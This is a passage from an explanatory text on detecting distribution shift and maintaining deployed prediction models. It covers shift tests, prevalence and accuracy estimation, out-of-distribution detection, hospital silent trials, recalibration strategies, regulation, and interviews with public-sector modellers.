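| One predicted probability at a time | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kernel test on pixels | 15% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Kernel test on compressed images | 27% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new images | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method tested the probabilities that the deployed model assigned to each of the ten classes, rather than the images themselves. A team already has these probabilities, and checking them takes far fewer tests than checking the hundreds or thousands of pixels in each image. But with 100 images, even this method missed more than half of the shifts. With 1,000 images, it detected 96 percent of large shifts and 40 percent of small ones.

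Teams can now run such tests with free software. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested three packages on aerial photographs. One network was 98 percent accurate on new images from the dataset it was trained on and 84 percent on images from another. A test closely related to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test consistently detected this change from batches of only 16 images, while other methods needed larger batches. These detection rates cover only shifted batches, so they don't show how often the tests would raise false alarms. The two datasets also came from different researchers and places, and such an abrupt change is probably easier to detect than a gradual one.

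Newer tests are also designed to locate the change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, which tests separately for changes in the inputs and in the outcomes, overall and in more detail. Testing for a change in outcomes still requires outcome data.

### Estimating prevalence from the predictions

A model's predictions can also show how much the frequency of the outcome has changed. The medical test in the earlier worked example is positive for 80 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people. If a share $\pi$ of people are ill, the share who test positive is

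$$r=0.8\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{r-0.1}{0.7}.$$

When 24 percent of people test positive, the prevalence is 0.14/0.7, or 20 percent. If the share of positives falls to 11.4 percent, the prevalence is 0.014/0.7, or 2 percent. Prevalence falls by a factor of ten while the share of positives only roughly halves, because most of the remaining positives are false.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed this method for modern classifiers and called it black-box shift estimation because it uses only the model's predictions. Epidemiologists had published a version for screening tests in 1966. With more than two outcomes, the team needs to know how often the model makes each prediction for each true outcome, and must solve a set of equations instead of one. The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated,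 but it must respond differently to different outcomes. If the test were positive for 10 percent of ill people as well as 10 percent of healthy people, the 0.7 in the formula would become zero and the share of positive results would not depend on prevalence.

The estimate also requires a large sample. Among 1,000 people, chance can easily move the share of positives by 2 percentage points, which becomes almost 3 points of prevalence after dividing by 0.7. The estimate of 2 percent is therefore compatible with a true prevalence anywhere from 0 to about 5 percent. With 100,000 people, the margin would be about 0.3 points.

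All of this assumes label shift, meaning here that the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the true prevalence is 2 percent but a new scanner lowers the specificity from 90 to 85 percent, 16.3 percent of people test positive and the formula gives a prevalence of 9 percent, more than four times the true figure. If sensitivity fell from 80 to 60 percent instead, the estimate would be 1.4 percent, a much smaller error, because so few people are ill.

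The share of positives alone rarely exposes such an error. A share below 10 percent or above 80 percent would be impossible under the formula, but any share in between fits some prevalence. Lipton and colleagues suggest a better check, which weights the old cases to match the estimated prevalence and then uses a kernel comparison of the full inputs to test whether they resemble the new cases. If they clearly don't, label shift is a poor description of what happened. If they do, the estimate is more credible, though the check could still miss a change in the chance of illness given the same inputs.

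### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A team can also estimate accuracy without outcomes. If a model is calibrated, its expected accuracy on a batch is its average confidence. Suppose last month the model was 95 percent confident in 800 of 1,000 predictions and 70 percent confident in the rest, which gives an expected accuracy of 90 percent. If this month's predictions are split evenly between the two levels, the estimate falls to 82.5 percent. The method works well for this kind of covariate shift, where hard cases become more common but the model's confidence stays calibrated.

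Like any check on the inputs alone, the confidence-based estimate cannot detect pure concept shift. If this month's inputs matched last month's but the predictions with 70 percent confidence were right only 40 percent of the time, the true accuracy would be 84 percent, but the estimate would stay at 90 percent. Leest and colleagues note that other methods for estimating performance without outcomes, including importance weighting, also commonly assume that $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed.

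Label shift also causes errors, which can be small for one measure and very large for another. At the clinic in the worked example, 67 percent of positive results and 95 percent of negative results are correct. Applying these figures to the screening programme's 114 positives and 886 negatives gives an estimated accuracy of 91.5 percent, close to the true 89.8 percent. But the estimated positive predictive value is still 67 percent, while the true value is 14 percent.

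### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

Sometimes the problem is a single strange input, such as a knee X-ray sent to a model that reads chest X-rays. The model should then abstain and pass the case to a person. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the aim as a model that can in effect answer "I don't know".

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a familiarity score and rejects inputs below a cut-off. Researchers usually choose the cut-off that accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, then report the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts. A detector that scored inputs at random would have a false-positive rate of 95 percent.

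The simplest score is the model's highest predicted probability. It is weak because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent over the classes the model was trained on. A model trained only on cats and dogs has to divide 100 percent between them even when the picture shows a boat. Other scores measure how far the input's embedding is from those of the training cases.

Almansour and Tonguz tested six scores for detecting shift in single aerial photographs. The scores needed no batch and took at most a few milliseconds per image, but they missed most of the shifted images, with false-positive rates between 83 and 88 percent. This failure is less serious than it appears because the shifted images showed the same kinds of scene as the training data. The network still classified 84 percent of them correctly, so rejecting them all would have discarded many correct answers.

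Spurious features make detection harder. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 70 percent of the pictures. On pictures without these birds, the average false-positive rate was 74 percent for scenes of land and water, which share the spurious feature, and 37 percent for unrelated pictures such as house numbers. The networks usually labelled the empty scenes by their background, calling 94 percent of the water scenes waterbirds.

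The correlation cannot explain the whole gap. When the background matched the bird only half the time, making it useless as a clue, the rates were still 60 percent for the scenes and about 19 percent for the unrelated pictures. Empty landscapes look more like the training pictures than house numbers do. Strengthening the correlation made both kinds of picture harder to detect, though results for the scenes varied by about 12 points between training runs. Scores based on embeddings had a rate of about 1 percent for the unrelated pictures, but the better of the two still accepted 58 percent of the scenes.

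More recent results are much better on some datasets. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) presents SPROD, a method that averages the embeddings of each class to get a prototype, or typical example. It finds the training cases that lie closer to another class's prototype than to their own. These are often exceptions to the spurious correlation, such as waterbirds on land, so SPROD gives them separate prototypes. It then scores each new input by its distance from the nearest prototype. The table shows false-positive rates for unfamiliar inputs that share a spurious feature with the training data.

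| Training data | Highest probability | Nearest training cases | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Cars in town and country | 97% | 43% | 19% |
| Animals | 84% | 80% | 70% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 74% | 70% | 58% |
| Average | 88% | 58% | 49% |

SPROD has the best average, but an older method that measures the distance to the nearest training cases does as well on Waterbirds. Much of the progress on that dataset therefore seems to come from measuring distance in the embeddings of a pretrained network. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse. On CelebA, where the unfamiliar inputs are bald men, no method did much better than guessing.

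Even a detector that works can cause a system to abstain on many familiar inputs. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar and a detector has SPROD's average rate of 49 percent. It will reject about 5 of the 10, along with 50 familiar inputs, so only about 9 percent of the inputs it rejects are unfamiliar. The unnecessary rejections may also be concentrated in particular groups. As Zohrabi and colleagues point out, a model that relies on a spurious feature can be less confident about a familiar case that lacks the feature than about an unfamiliar one that has it. If a bird classifier relied on the background in this way, abstaining when confidence was low would reject many images of waterbirds on land and accept images of empty lakes.

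### Why a detected shift is not yet a reason to act

With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose the average age of patients rises from 62.0 to 62.3, with a standard deviation of 15 years. A test comparing 1,000 earlier patients with 1,000 new ones will probably miss this rise. With 100,000 in each group, the difference is about 4.5 times its standard error, so the test will almost certainly raise an alarm.

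Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in real image collections. Their tests detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. In another collection, they trained a model on objects photographed from one side and evaluated it on the same objects photographed from the other side. The tests detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall.

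One suggested way to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones is to obtain true labels for the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, then check the model's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking a whole batch, but the labels aren't always available. A radiologist can label an X-ray today, but nobody yet knows whether a new borrower will default. Because the method focuses on the most unusual cases, it can also make a shift that affects few people look worse than it is overall.

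An alert doesn't identify the cause either. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave and sends them offers. A sudden change in its predictions could come from a failed data job, a new version of the model, a change in which customers the company contacts, or a real change in behaviour. The paper proposes mapping how each quantity depends on others, then searching for the earliest point where a relation has changed. It does not test these maps on a working system.

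### Counterfactual model testing

Leest and colleagues (2026) use the distinction between real changes and data faults to estimate a model's performance. Their main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users to their listening records and enters zeros, which leaves their true risk of leaving unchanged. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, but retraining might help in the first, while the second needs a software repair.

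Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed. Leest and colleagues used it to estimate the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. The average error was 0.01 when they simulated a real change in behaviour and 0.16 when they simulated the matching failure. In the second case, the correction made the estimate worse than assuming that nothing had changed, which would have given an error of 0.09.

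Counterfactual model testing reproduces both kinds of change on old cases with known outcomes. If the records show that matching now fails for half the users, the team sets the listening figures to zero for half of the old users. It then weights the old users to resemble the current ones, using only inputs that the fault did not affect, and scores the model on the altered data. Repeating the test with one fault removed estimates how much repairing that fault would help.

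In the streaming example with missing data, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The method generally did best on the other datasets too, but assuming no change was slightly more accurate for estimating the F1 score of a loan default model with missing data.

The researchers also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring with five faults and a 37-day delay before outcomes arrived. In week 6, the most visible fault was a failure in matching that affected a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a less conspicuous error in the payment data would have helped most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance, just as the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, but a concept shift would produce this kind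 of failure, because the method keeps using the old relation between customers and outcomes.

All the faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the method received a correct list of them. A real team would have to find the faults first and could reproduce only those its software records in enough detail.

### RADAR and the Atlanta police zones

Even a real change that alters performance may leave the best decision unchanged. If demand for police doubles everywhere in a city, response times get worse, but the boundaries that shared the work equally still do so. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, therefore test the decision itself. Their method, RADAR, estimates how much worse the current decision $z_0$ is than the best available one under the new distribution $q$:

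$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[f(z_0;X,\theta)\right]-\min_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[f(z;X,\theta)\right].$$

Here $f$ is the cost of a decision and $\theta$ describes the planner's priorities, such as the weight on response times relative to workload. Planners rarely write these weights down, so RADAR infers them by finding values that make the original decision the best one for the old data. It then uses half of the new data to find a better decision and the other half to compare that decision with the original. It raises an alarm only if the gap is significantly larger than a tolerance the user chose.

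In one experiment, a shop divides its space between clothing, footwear and accessories, and pictures of products represent demand. Replacing some types of clothing with others changes the pictures but not the best division of space. When this change was largest, a standard two-sample test raised an alarm in every trial, while RADAR raised one in 6 percent of trials, close to its intended false alarm rate of 5 percent. When the best division did change, RADAR detected the largest shift in 68 percent of trials but a smaller one in only 14 percent. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a decision is still good.

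Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the police zones that Atlanta used from December 2011 to March 2019. A conventional test for change exceeded its threshold at every check, so it gave no guidance on when to redraw the zones. RADAR, with a tolerance of 20 percent, first raised an alarm in June 2016. A separate analysis found that workload differences between zones grew by 18 percent in 2017, and the plan that replaced the zones in 2019 reduced the imbalance by 43 percent.

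This order of events is encouraging, but it comes from one city, and the researchers ran the test in retrospect. Nobody knows when the old zones became inadequate, and a better plan might have existed before 2016. The result also depends on the assumption that the planners wanted to balance workload and response times. If several sets of priorities explain the original zones equally well but lead to different conclusions, more data on police calls will not show which conclusion is right.

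### False alarms under repeated testing

A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate is tolerable if run once but not if run daily. If nothing changes and the daily results are independent, it will raise about 18 false alarms a year, with a 79 percent chance of at least one in the first 30 days. In the streaming simulation, Leest and colleagues checked for five possible faults each week for 12 weeks at a 10 percent significance level. If there had been no faults, those 60 tests could have produced about six false alarms.

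A team can apply the Bonferroni correction over time as well as over inputs. For 28 inputs tested daily for a year, the team would react only to p-values below about 0.0005 percent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5 percent but makes small shifts very hard to detect. The team can instead wait for two alarms in a row, which delays the response by a day. If the daily tests are independent and run at the 5 percent level, two false alarms in a row would occur about once a year.

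Consecutive tests are rarely independent. If a daily test covers the past 30 days, it uses almost the same data as the previous day's test, and a chance fluctuation can keep the alarm on for weeks. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data as an open problem, and Zheng and colleagues left explicit control of repeated testing to future work. A practical substitute is to run the monitor on a past period when the model worked well and raise the threshold until the number of alarms is acceptable.

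None of these corrections removes alarms about real but harmless changes. A hospital's weekend patients differ from its weekday patients, so a monitor with enough data that compares each day with the yearly average will keep flagging weekends, no matter how strict its threshold. Comparing Saturdays with earlier Saturdays would prevent those weekend alarms.

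## Local validation, silent trials and controlled updates

Monitoring can show that a model has got worse only if the hospital knows how well it worked there at first. The developer's figures for an imported model come from other patients, so the hospital has to measure the model's initial performance on its own patients.

A hypothetical score from 0 to 100 predicts which patients on ordinary wards will later need intensive care. The developer reports that a threshold of 40 catches 70 percent of the patients who will need it. A hospital wants to adopt the score. It has 5,000 ward patients a year, of whom 2 percent later need intensive care.

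### Comparing uses and testing old records

The staff first compare the developer's intended use with their own, checking which patients the score is for, what outcome it predicts, when the software calculates it and how staff should respond to a high value. The outcome needs particular care in this example because a hospital with few intensive care beds admits only its sickest patients to them, so the same patient could count as a positive case at one hospital and a negative case at another. If the uses differ too much, the hospital can restrict the score to suitable wards or reject it before testing.

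Inputs that reflect how a hospital organises care are another warning sign. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that nobody should expect a model with such inputs to work everywhere. They would want an explanation if a model that predicts readmissions performed equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

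Next, the staff run the score on last year's records, whose outcomes they already know. To avoid leakage, they must leave out entries added or corrected after each prediction. This test takes little effort and can quickly rule out an unsuitable model.

### How many cases a local test needs

In 2016 Gary Collins and colleagues recommended at least 100 positive cases for an external validation, and preferably 200. The number of patients needed is the number of positive cases divided by the prevalence. At 2 percent prevalence, 100 cases require 100/0.02 = 5,000 patients, which is a year's worth at this hospital.

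Even 100 cases give only a rough estimate of the score's sensitivity. If the score flags 70 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 79 percent. Narrowing the margin to 5 percentage points either way would take about 320 cases, or 16,000 patients. A hospital with 1,000 ward patients a year would need five years to collect 100 cases, and by then its patients or records system might have changed.

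Negative cases are much easier to collect, so the smaller hospital could estimate the false alarm rate to within about 2 percentage points in a single year. It would need longer to learn how many patients the score misses.

Even large health systems can have too few cases in some subgroups to measure a model's performance precisely. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic sepsis model on 103,818 encounters over about a year, but only 30 of the sepsis cases were in Asian patients. If the model caught 60 percent of those 30, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way.

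Rare conditions can make local testing slower still. Angkurawaranon, Jitmahawong and colleagues (2025), in *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, tested a model that identifies the cause of bleeding in the brain from CT scans. Ten years of records at a Bangkok hospital yielded only 69 usable scans. The model's accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 79 percent at the Chiang Mai hospital where its developers built it. It recognised 12 of the 23 bleeds caused by malformed blood vessels, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 71 percent.

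### Pooling several hospitals

Small hospitals can combine their results, but the average may hide a failure at one of them. Suppose five hospitals have 20 positive cases each, and the score identifies 14 of the 20 at four hospitals but only 6 at the fifth. The pooled sensitivity is 62 percent, which might look acceptable to all five, although sensitivity at the fifth is only 30 percent.

The accuracy of the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a hospital patient will become dangerously ill, can vary widely between hospitals. Patel and colleagues calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.79 from 15 sets of results, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. But in one study that contributed results from seven hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

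A better method, partial pooling, moves each hospital's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the hospital has fewer cases. With 20 cases, chance alone typically shifts a sensitivity of 62 percent by about 11 points. If true sensitivities also vary between hospitals by about 11 points, the best estimate for the fifth hospital is 46 percent, halfway between its own 30 percent and the 62 percent average. This estimate is more stable than the raw figure, but it will be too high if the fifth hospital really is unusual.

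Hospitals should also each calculate AUROC before combining their results. Otherwise a model can raise its score by recognising the hospital, as the pneumonia network did. And they need to test the same model against the same outcome; they no longer have the same model if each has tuned its own copy.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model scores current patients but the staff treating them do not see the results. This tests the live data feed as well as the model. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto, for a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage that will require surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, it was 0.50, and the model flagged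 every kidney.

The team first suspected a change in the patients. The new infants were younger on average, and more of the blockages were on the right side. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs before giving them to the model raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images, and it scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

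The first of these improved scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers looked for the fault in the same images they used to measure the repair. The second trial did not have this problem, but its 75 observations of blocked kidneys came from only 28 patients.

The threshold didn't transfer as well as the ranking. Kwong and colleagues had chosen it to catch 90 percent of blockages. After the format repair, it caught 98 percent in the first trial but also flagged 68 percent of the kidneys without a blockage. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC of 0.85 would have missed this high false-positive rate.

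A silent trial should last longer when the outcome is rarer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions. The model predicted length of stay, so every admission provided a useful outcome. With an outcome that affects 2 percent of patients, the same run would have produced only about 21 positive cases.

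*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for running one. Most papers reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was clinically true at the site.

### Setting the threshold and releasing the model

The silent trial also provides the data needed to choose a local threshold. Suppose that in six months our hospital scores 2,500 patients, 50 of whom later need intensive care. At the developer's threshold of 40, the score flags 35 of the 50 and 245 other patients. That is about 11 alerts a week, of which one in eight is correct. At a threshold of 55, it flags 25 of the 50 and 74 other patients, or about 4 alerts a week, of which about a quarter are correct.

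The lower threshold is probably better if an alert means a short visit from a nurse, but the higher one may be better if it calls an intensive care doctor away from other patients. Copying another hospital's threshold would be unsafe, as the sepsis model's results at four health systems show. The staff should also check their choice on later patients, because a threshold usually looks a little better on the cases they used to choose it.

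The hospital can then release the alerts on one ward while the score keeps running silently on the others. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent running cannot directly show whether a tool reduces workload or changes clinical decisions, so the hospital has to measure these effects now. Choosing at random the order in which wards get the alerts makes the comparison fairer. Before the release, managers should write down what would make them turn the alerts off, such as more than 20 alerts a week or staff ignoring most of them.

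From this point on, the alerts can change the outcomes, which also affects comparisons between versions. When the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study switched to the second version of the sepsis model, they kept the first running silently. Both versions scored the same patients, but only the new version's alerts could lead to earlier treatment.

### Why one validation is not enough

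Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give three reasons why a good result at one site doesn't show that a model will work elsewhere or later. Patients vary between places, measurement procedures vary, and both change over time. Youssef and colleagues therefore propose testing a model before every local deployment and repeating the test regularly. They add that staff in different places respond differently to the same score, so only a local test can show whether the score is useful there.

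This argument supports local testing more strongly than it supports replacing external validation. A hospital with 20 positive cases a year can't learn much from its own data, so results from many other hospitals are its best evidence of how widely performance varies. Even a hospital with 100 positive cases a year would usually miss a fall in sensitivity from 70 to 60 percent if it compared one year with the next. It makes more sense to retest once enough new cases have accumulated, and also after any major change in records, equipment or treatment.

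### Choosing a repair

If a test shows a problem, the staff should choose the smallest repair that addresses it.

| Repair | What it changes | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | When people act | Too many or too few alerts for the staff or the harms involved |
| Recalibrate the intercept | All risks, in the same direction | Risks too high or too low overall |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | Also the spread of the risks | Risks too extreme or too close together |
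| Refit | The weight of every input | Wrong patients at the top of the ranking |
| Withdraw | Whether anyone uses the model | No affordable repair makes it useful |

Both kinds of recalibration use the formula

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=a+b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}.$$

For intercept recalibration, the staff keep $b$ at 1 and estimate only $a$ from local outcomes, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. To recalibrate the slope as well, they estimate both $a$ and $b$. With $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, for example, a predicted risk of 90 percent becomes 75 percent and 10 percent becomes 25 percent.

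*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* describes three updates to an imported score for heart and lung complications after lung surgery in China, two by recalibration and one by refitting. Recalibrating the intercept roughly halved every patient's predicted odds. Recalibrating the slope as well multiplied the weight of every input by about 1.3. Refitting changed the weights individually, and the weight for open-chest surgery went from +0.50 to −0.92, so it now lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. But refitting raised the AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.703, a tiny gain compared with confidence intervals about 0.12 wide. All three updates gave adequate calibration, so there was little reason to prefer refitting.

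A hospital should treat the repaired model as a new version. It should fit the repair on one group of patients, test it on a later group, and run the new version silently beside the old one before switching. Keeping the old version available lets the hospital reverse a bad update. If the model's own alerts have changed outcomes, those outcomes are not a safe basis for any of these repairs except withdrawal.

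### How the repairs compare over time

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested repeated updates of a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on American patients from 2007 to 2009, 17.8 percent of whom died, and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, 13.2 percent of whom died. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

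| Strategy | Brier score, updating every quarter | AUROC, every quarter | Calibration slope, every quarter | Calibration slope, every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Quarterly refitting did worst because it estimated 15 parameters from about 60 deaths. When each refit used the latest two years of data instead of one quarter, its AUROC rose to 0.602 and its Brier score matched recalibration's. Predicting the average death rate for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.115. The model did worse than this baseline without updates and only slightly better with recalibration, which suggests that it needed better inputs more than frequent updates.

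Updates would also have been slower in practice. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with each quarter's one-year outcomes and tested it on the next quarter's patients, but a hospital would have had to wait a year to learn those outcomes.

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, measured how much new data each repair needs. They used a 2015 survey of American school students to build a score that estimates from 14 answers whether a student has attempted suicide in the past year. In four later surveys, the score's AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of them.

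With 250 new students, about 25 of whom would have reported an attempt, refitting lowered the median AUROC by around 0.04. Intercept recalibration did better in all 50 repetitions. With 1,000 students, or about 100 reported attempts, it brought the score close to good calibration in 76 to 88 percent of repetitions, and with 2,000 students in 92 to 100 percent. Youssef and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on data from the silent trial and say that even small amounts can be valuable. These results support the claim about small amounts for recalibration but not for refitting.

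Refitting can be the better choice when there is enough data. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* tested updates to a model that predicts how early pregnancies will develop. A statistical procedure for choosing between the updates selected refitting, both at a later time and in another place. At the later time, however, refitting lowered the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.157, while recalibrating only the intercept and slope lowered it to 0.158.

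Updating a model on a fixed schedule can also do harm when nothing has changed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which updates made calibration slightly worse when the event rate was constant, because they followed chance variation. When the rate was rising or falling, the predictions of the model without updates drifted further from the truth at each step. It is therefore safer to schedule tests of whether a model needs updating than to schedule the updates themselves.

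### How many hospitals test locally

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it. In a 2024 national survey analysed by ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, 82 percent of these hospitals had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74 percent for bias. After deployment, 79 percent had evaluated or monitored models. Fewer hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models, but the shares rose from 63 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44 to 57 percent for bias.

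MedTech Dive cites a lower figure from a study of the 2023 survey, in which 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them. That is close to ONC's 63 percent for hospitals that tested all or most of their models that year, and far below its 80 percent for those that tested any. Most of the difference between 61 and 82 percent therefore probably comes from how the analysts counted, not from a sudden improvement.

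Hospitals reported these percentages themselves, and only about half of those invited in 2024 responded. The percentages don't show how many positive cases a test included or whether a bad result stopped anyone from using a model. Small and rural hospitals were less likely to report local tests, and they have the fewest cases to test with.

Sharing results could help hospitals, because many of them buy from the same supplier. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69 percent of hospitals in a 2025 survey used predictive AI, and that 74 percent of those used models from the company that supplied their records software.

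### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop or sell AI systems. For high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits, Article 10 says that training, validation and testing data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. An organisation that uses such a system must monitor it and, if it controls the input data, ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

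The Act sets no minimum number of local cases and doesn't expressly require the user to measure accuracy on local records before using a system. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't require a new assessment. None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

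The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, including adjustments for particular hospitals if the plan covers them. The plans are voluntary, and some decision-support software falls outside the FDA's device rules. An authorised plan doesn't oblige a hospital to check that an update works on its own patients.

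TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 guideline with 27 items for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe the setting, patients, outcome and sample size, how the test data differ from the development data, and any updates to the model. This gives a hospital much of what it needs to compare the model's intended use with its own. But the guideline sets no standard of performance, so a study can follow every item and report a model that works badly. It also applies only to written reports of studies, and a hospital can test a model, or skip the test, without publishing anything.

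According to HIT Consultant, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026. The certification's standards include monitoring and validating safety performance.

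## What teams running decision-support systems do in practice

Most of what researchers know about how staff cope with a failing model comes from interviews. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who built, bought or managed machine learning systems for public bodies in five OECD countries. The interviewees worked in fields such as taxation, policing, justice and child protection.

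The interviews took place in late 2016 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewer took detailed notes instead of recording, because public bodies often forbid recordings and people speak less freely when recorded. The researchers don't name the countries, though they say the United States was not one of them. They looked for variety, not a representative sample, so their cases, which rest on the interviewees' own accounts, show what kinds of problem occur but not how common they are.

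### When data collectors change what they look for

A modeller in a regional police department described a model that predicted where human trafficking was happening. The department had very few reports of trafficking. Then someone in its intelligence unit received a tip-off and looked into car washes, which the police had barely investigated before. After that, the model predicted trafficking only at car washes, and the modeller said the police had "produced models that tell us where car washes are".

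Trafficking does occur at car washes, but the data can't show whether car washes are riskier than places that nobody checked. Suppose a region has 500 car washes and 500 nail bars, and trafficking occurs at 2 percent of each. If police inspect 400 car washes and 50 nail bars and find every case at the places they inspect, they record eight cases at car washes and one at a nail bar. A model trained on these counts would rate car washes as eight times as dangerous. Dividing the cases by the number of inspections gives 2 percent for both, but the modeller can do this only if someone records the inspections that found nothing.

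Veale and colleagues think that better communication with data collectors might help, but that it is difficult. Officers and auditors collect data for their own work and may not know that a model uses it. They would have to learn which changes affect a statistical model. Many changes are gradual, unplanned shifts in habit, so nobody can announce them. A new sentencing law should at least be visible in advance, though, and a modeller at a justice ministry said such a law can bring different kinds of people into prison.

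A model can change how people collect the data used to train its successors. One tax agency told its auditors what outcome the model was built to predict, such as a bankruptcy within six months, but withheld the risk indicators for each business. An official there feared that auditors would otherwise follow the indicators instead of the model's output in their investigations. Because auditors' findings become training data for later models, this could affect those models' predictions.

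### Removing a pattern by hand

The police modeller also built a model to predict when the force would need the most staff for missing-person reports. One mother called whenever her child was out after 10 p.m., then usually called back about half an hour later to say everything was fine. Her calls made it look as though children always went missing at 10 p.m., so the modeller removed her from the data by hand.

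This repair was sensible for one obvious pattern, but it would not work for most spurious patterns. The modeller could recognise a single caller, but would probably have missed 50 families with a similar habit. The pattern would also return at the next retraining unless the team excluded the mother's new calls. Removing her calls could make the model slightly underestimate the work at 10 p.m., because officers spent some time following up if she didn't call back. The modeller could have checked the repair by comparing both versions' forecasts with the next few weeks of calls, but Veale and colleagues report no such test.

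Some teams left out predictive features on principle. The justice ministry's modeller excluded race from a model of reoffending, although a foreign academic had asked why the ministry didn't use something so predictive. The modeller reasoned that the model learned from convictions, and people of some races may be more likely to be convicted for the same behaviour. A contractor who built a risk score for knife crime among gang members instead trained the model with and without sensitive variables, showed the police how much those variables improved the predictions, and let them choose between the two versions.

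### Retraining a model that police act on

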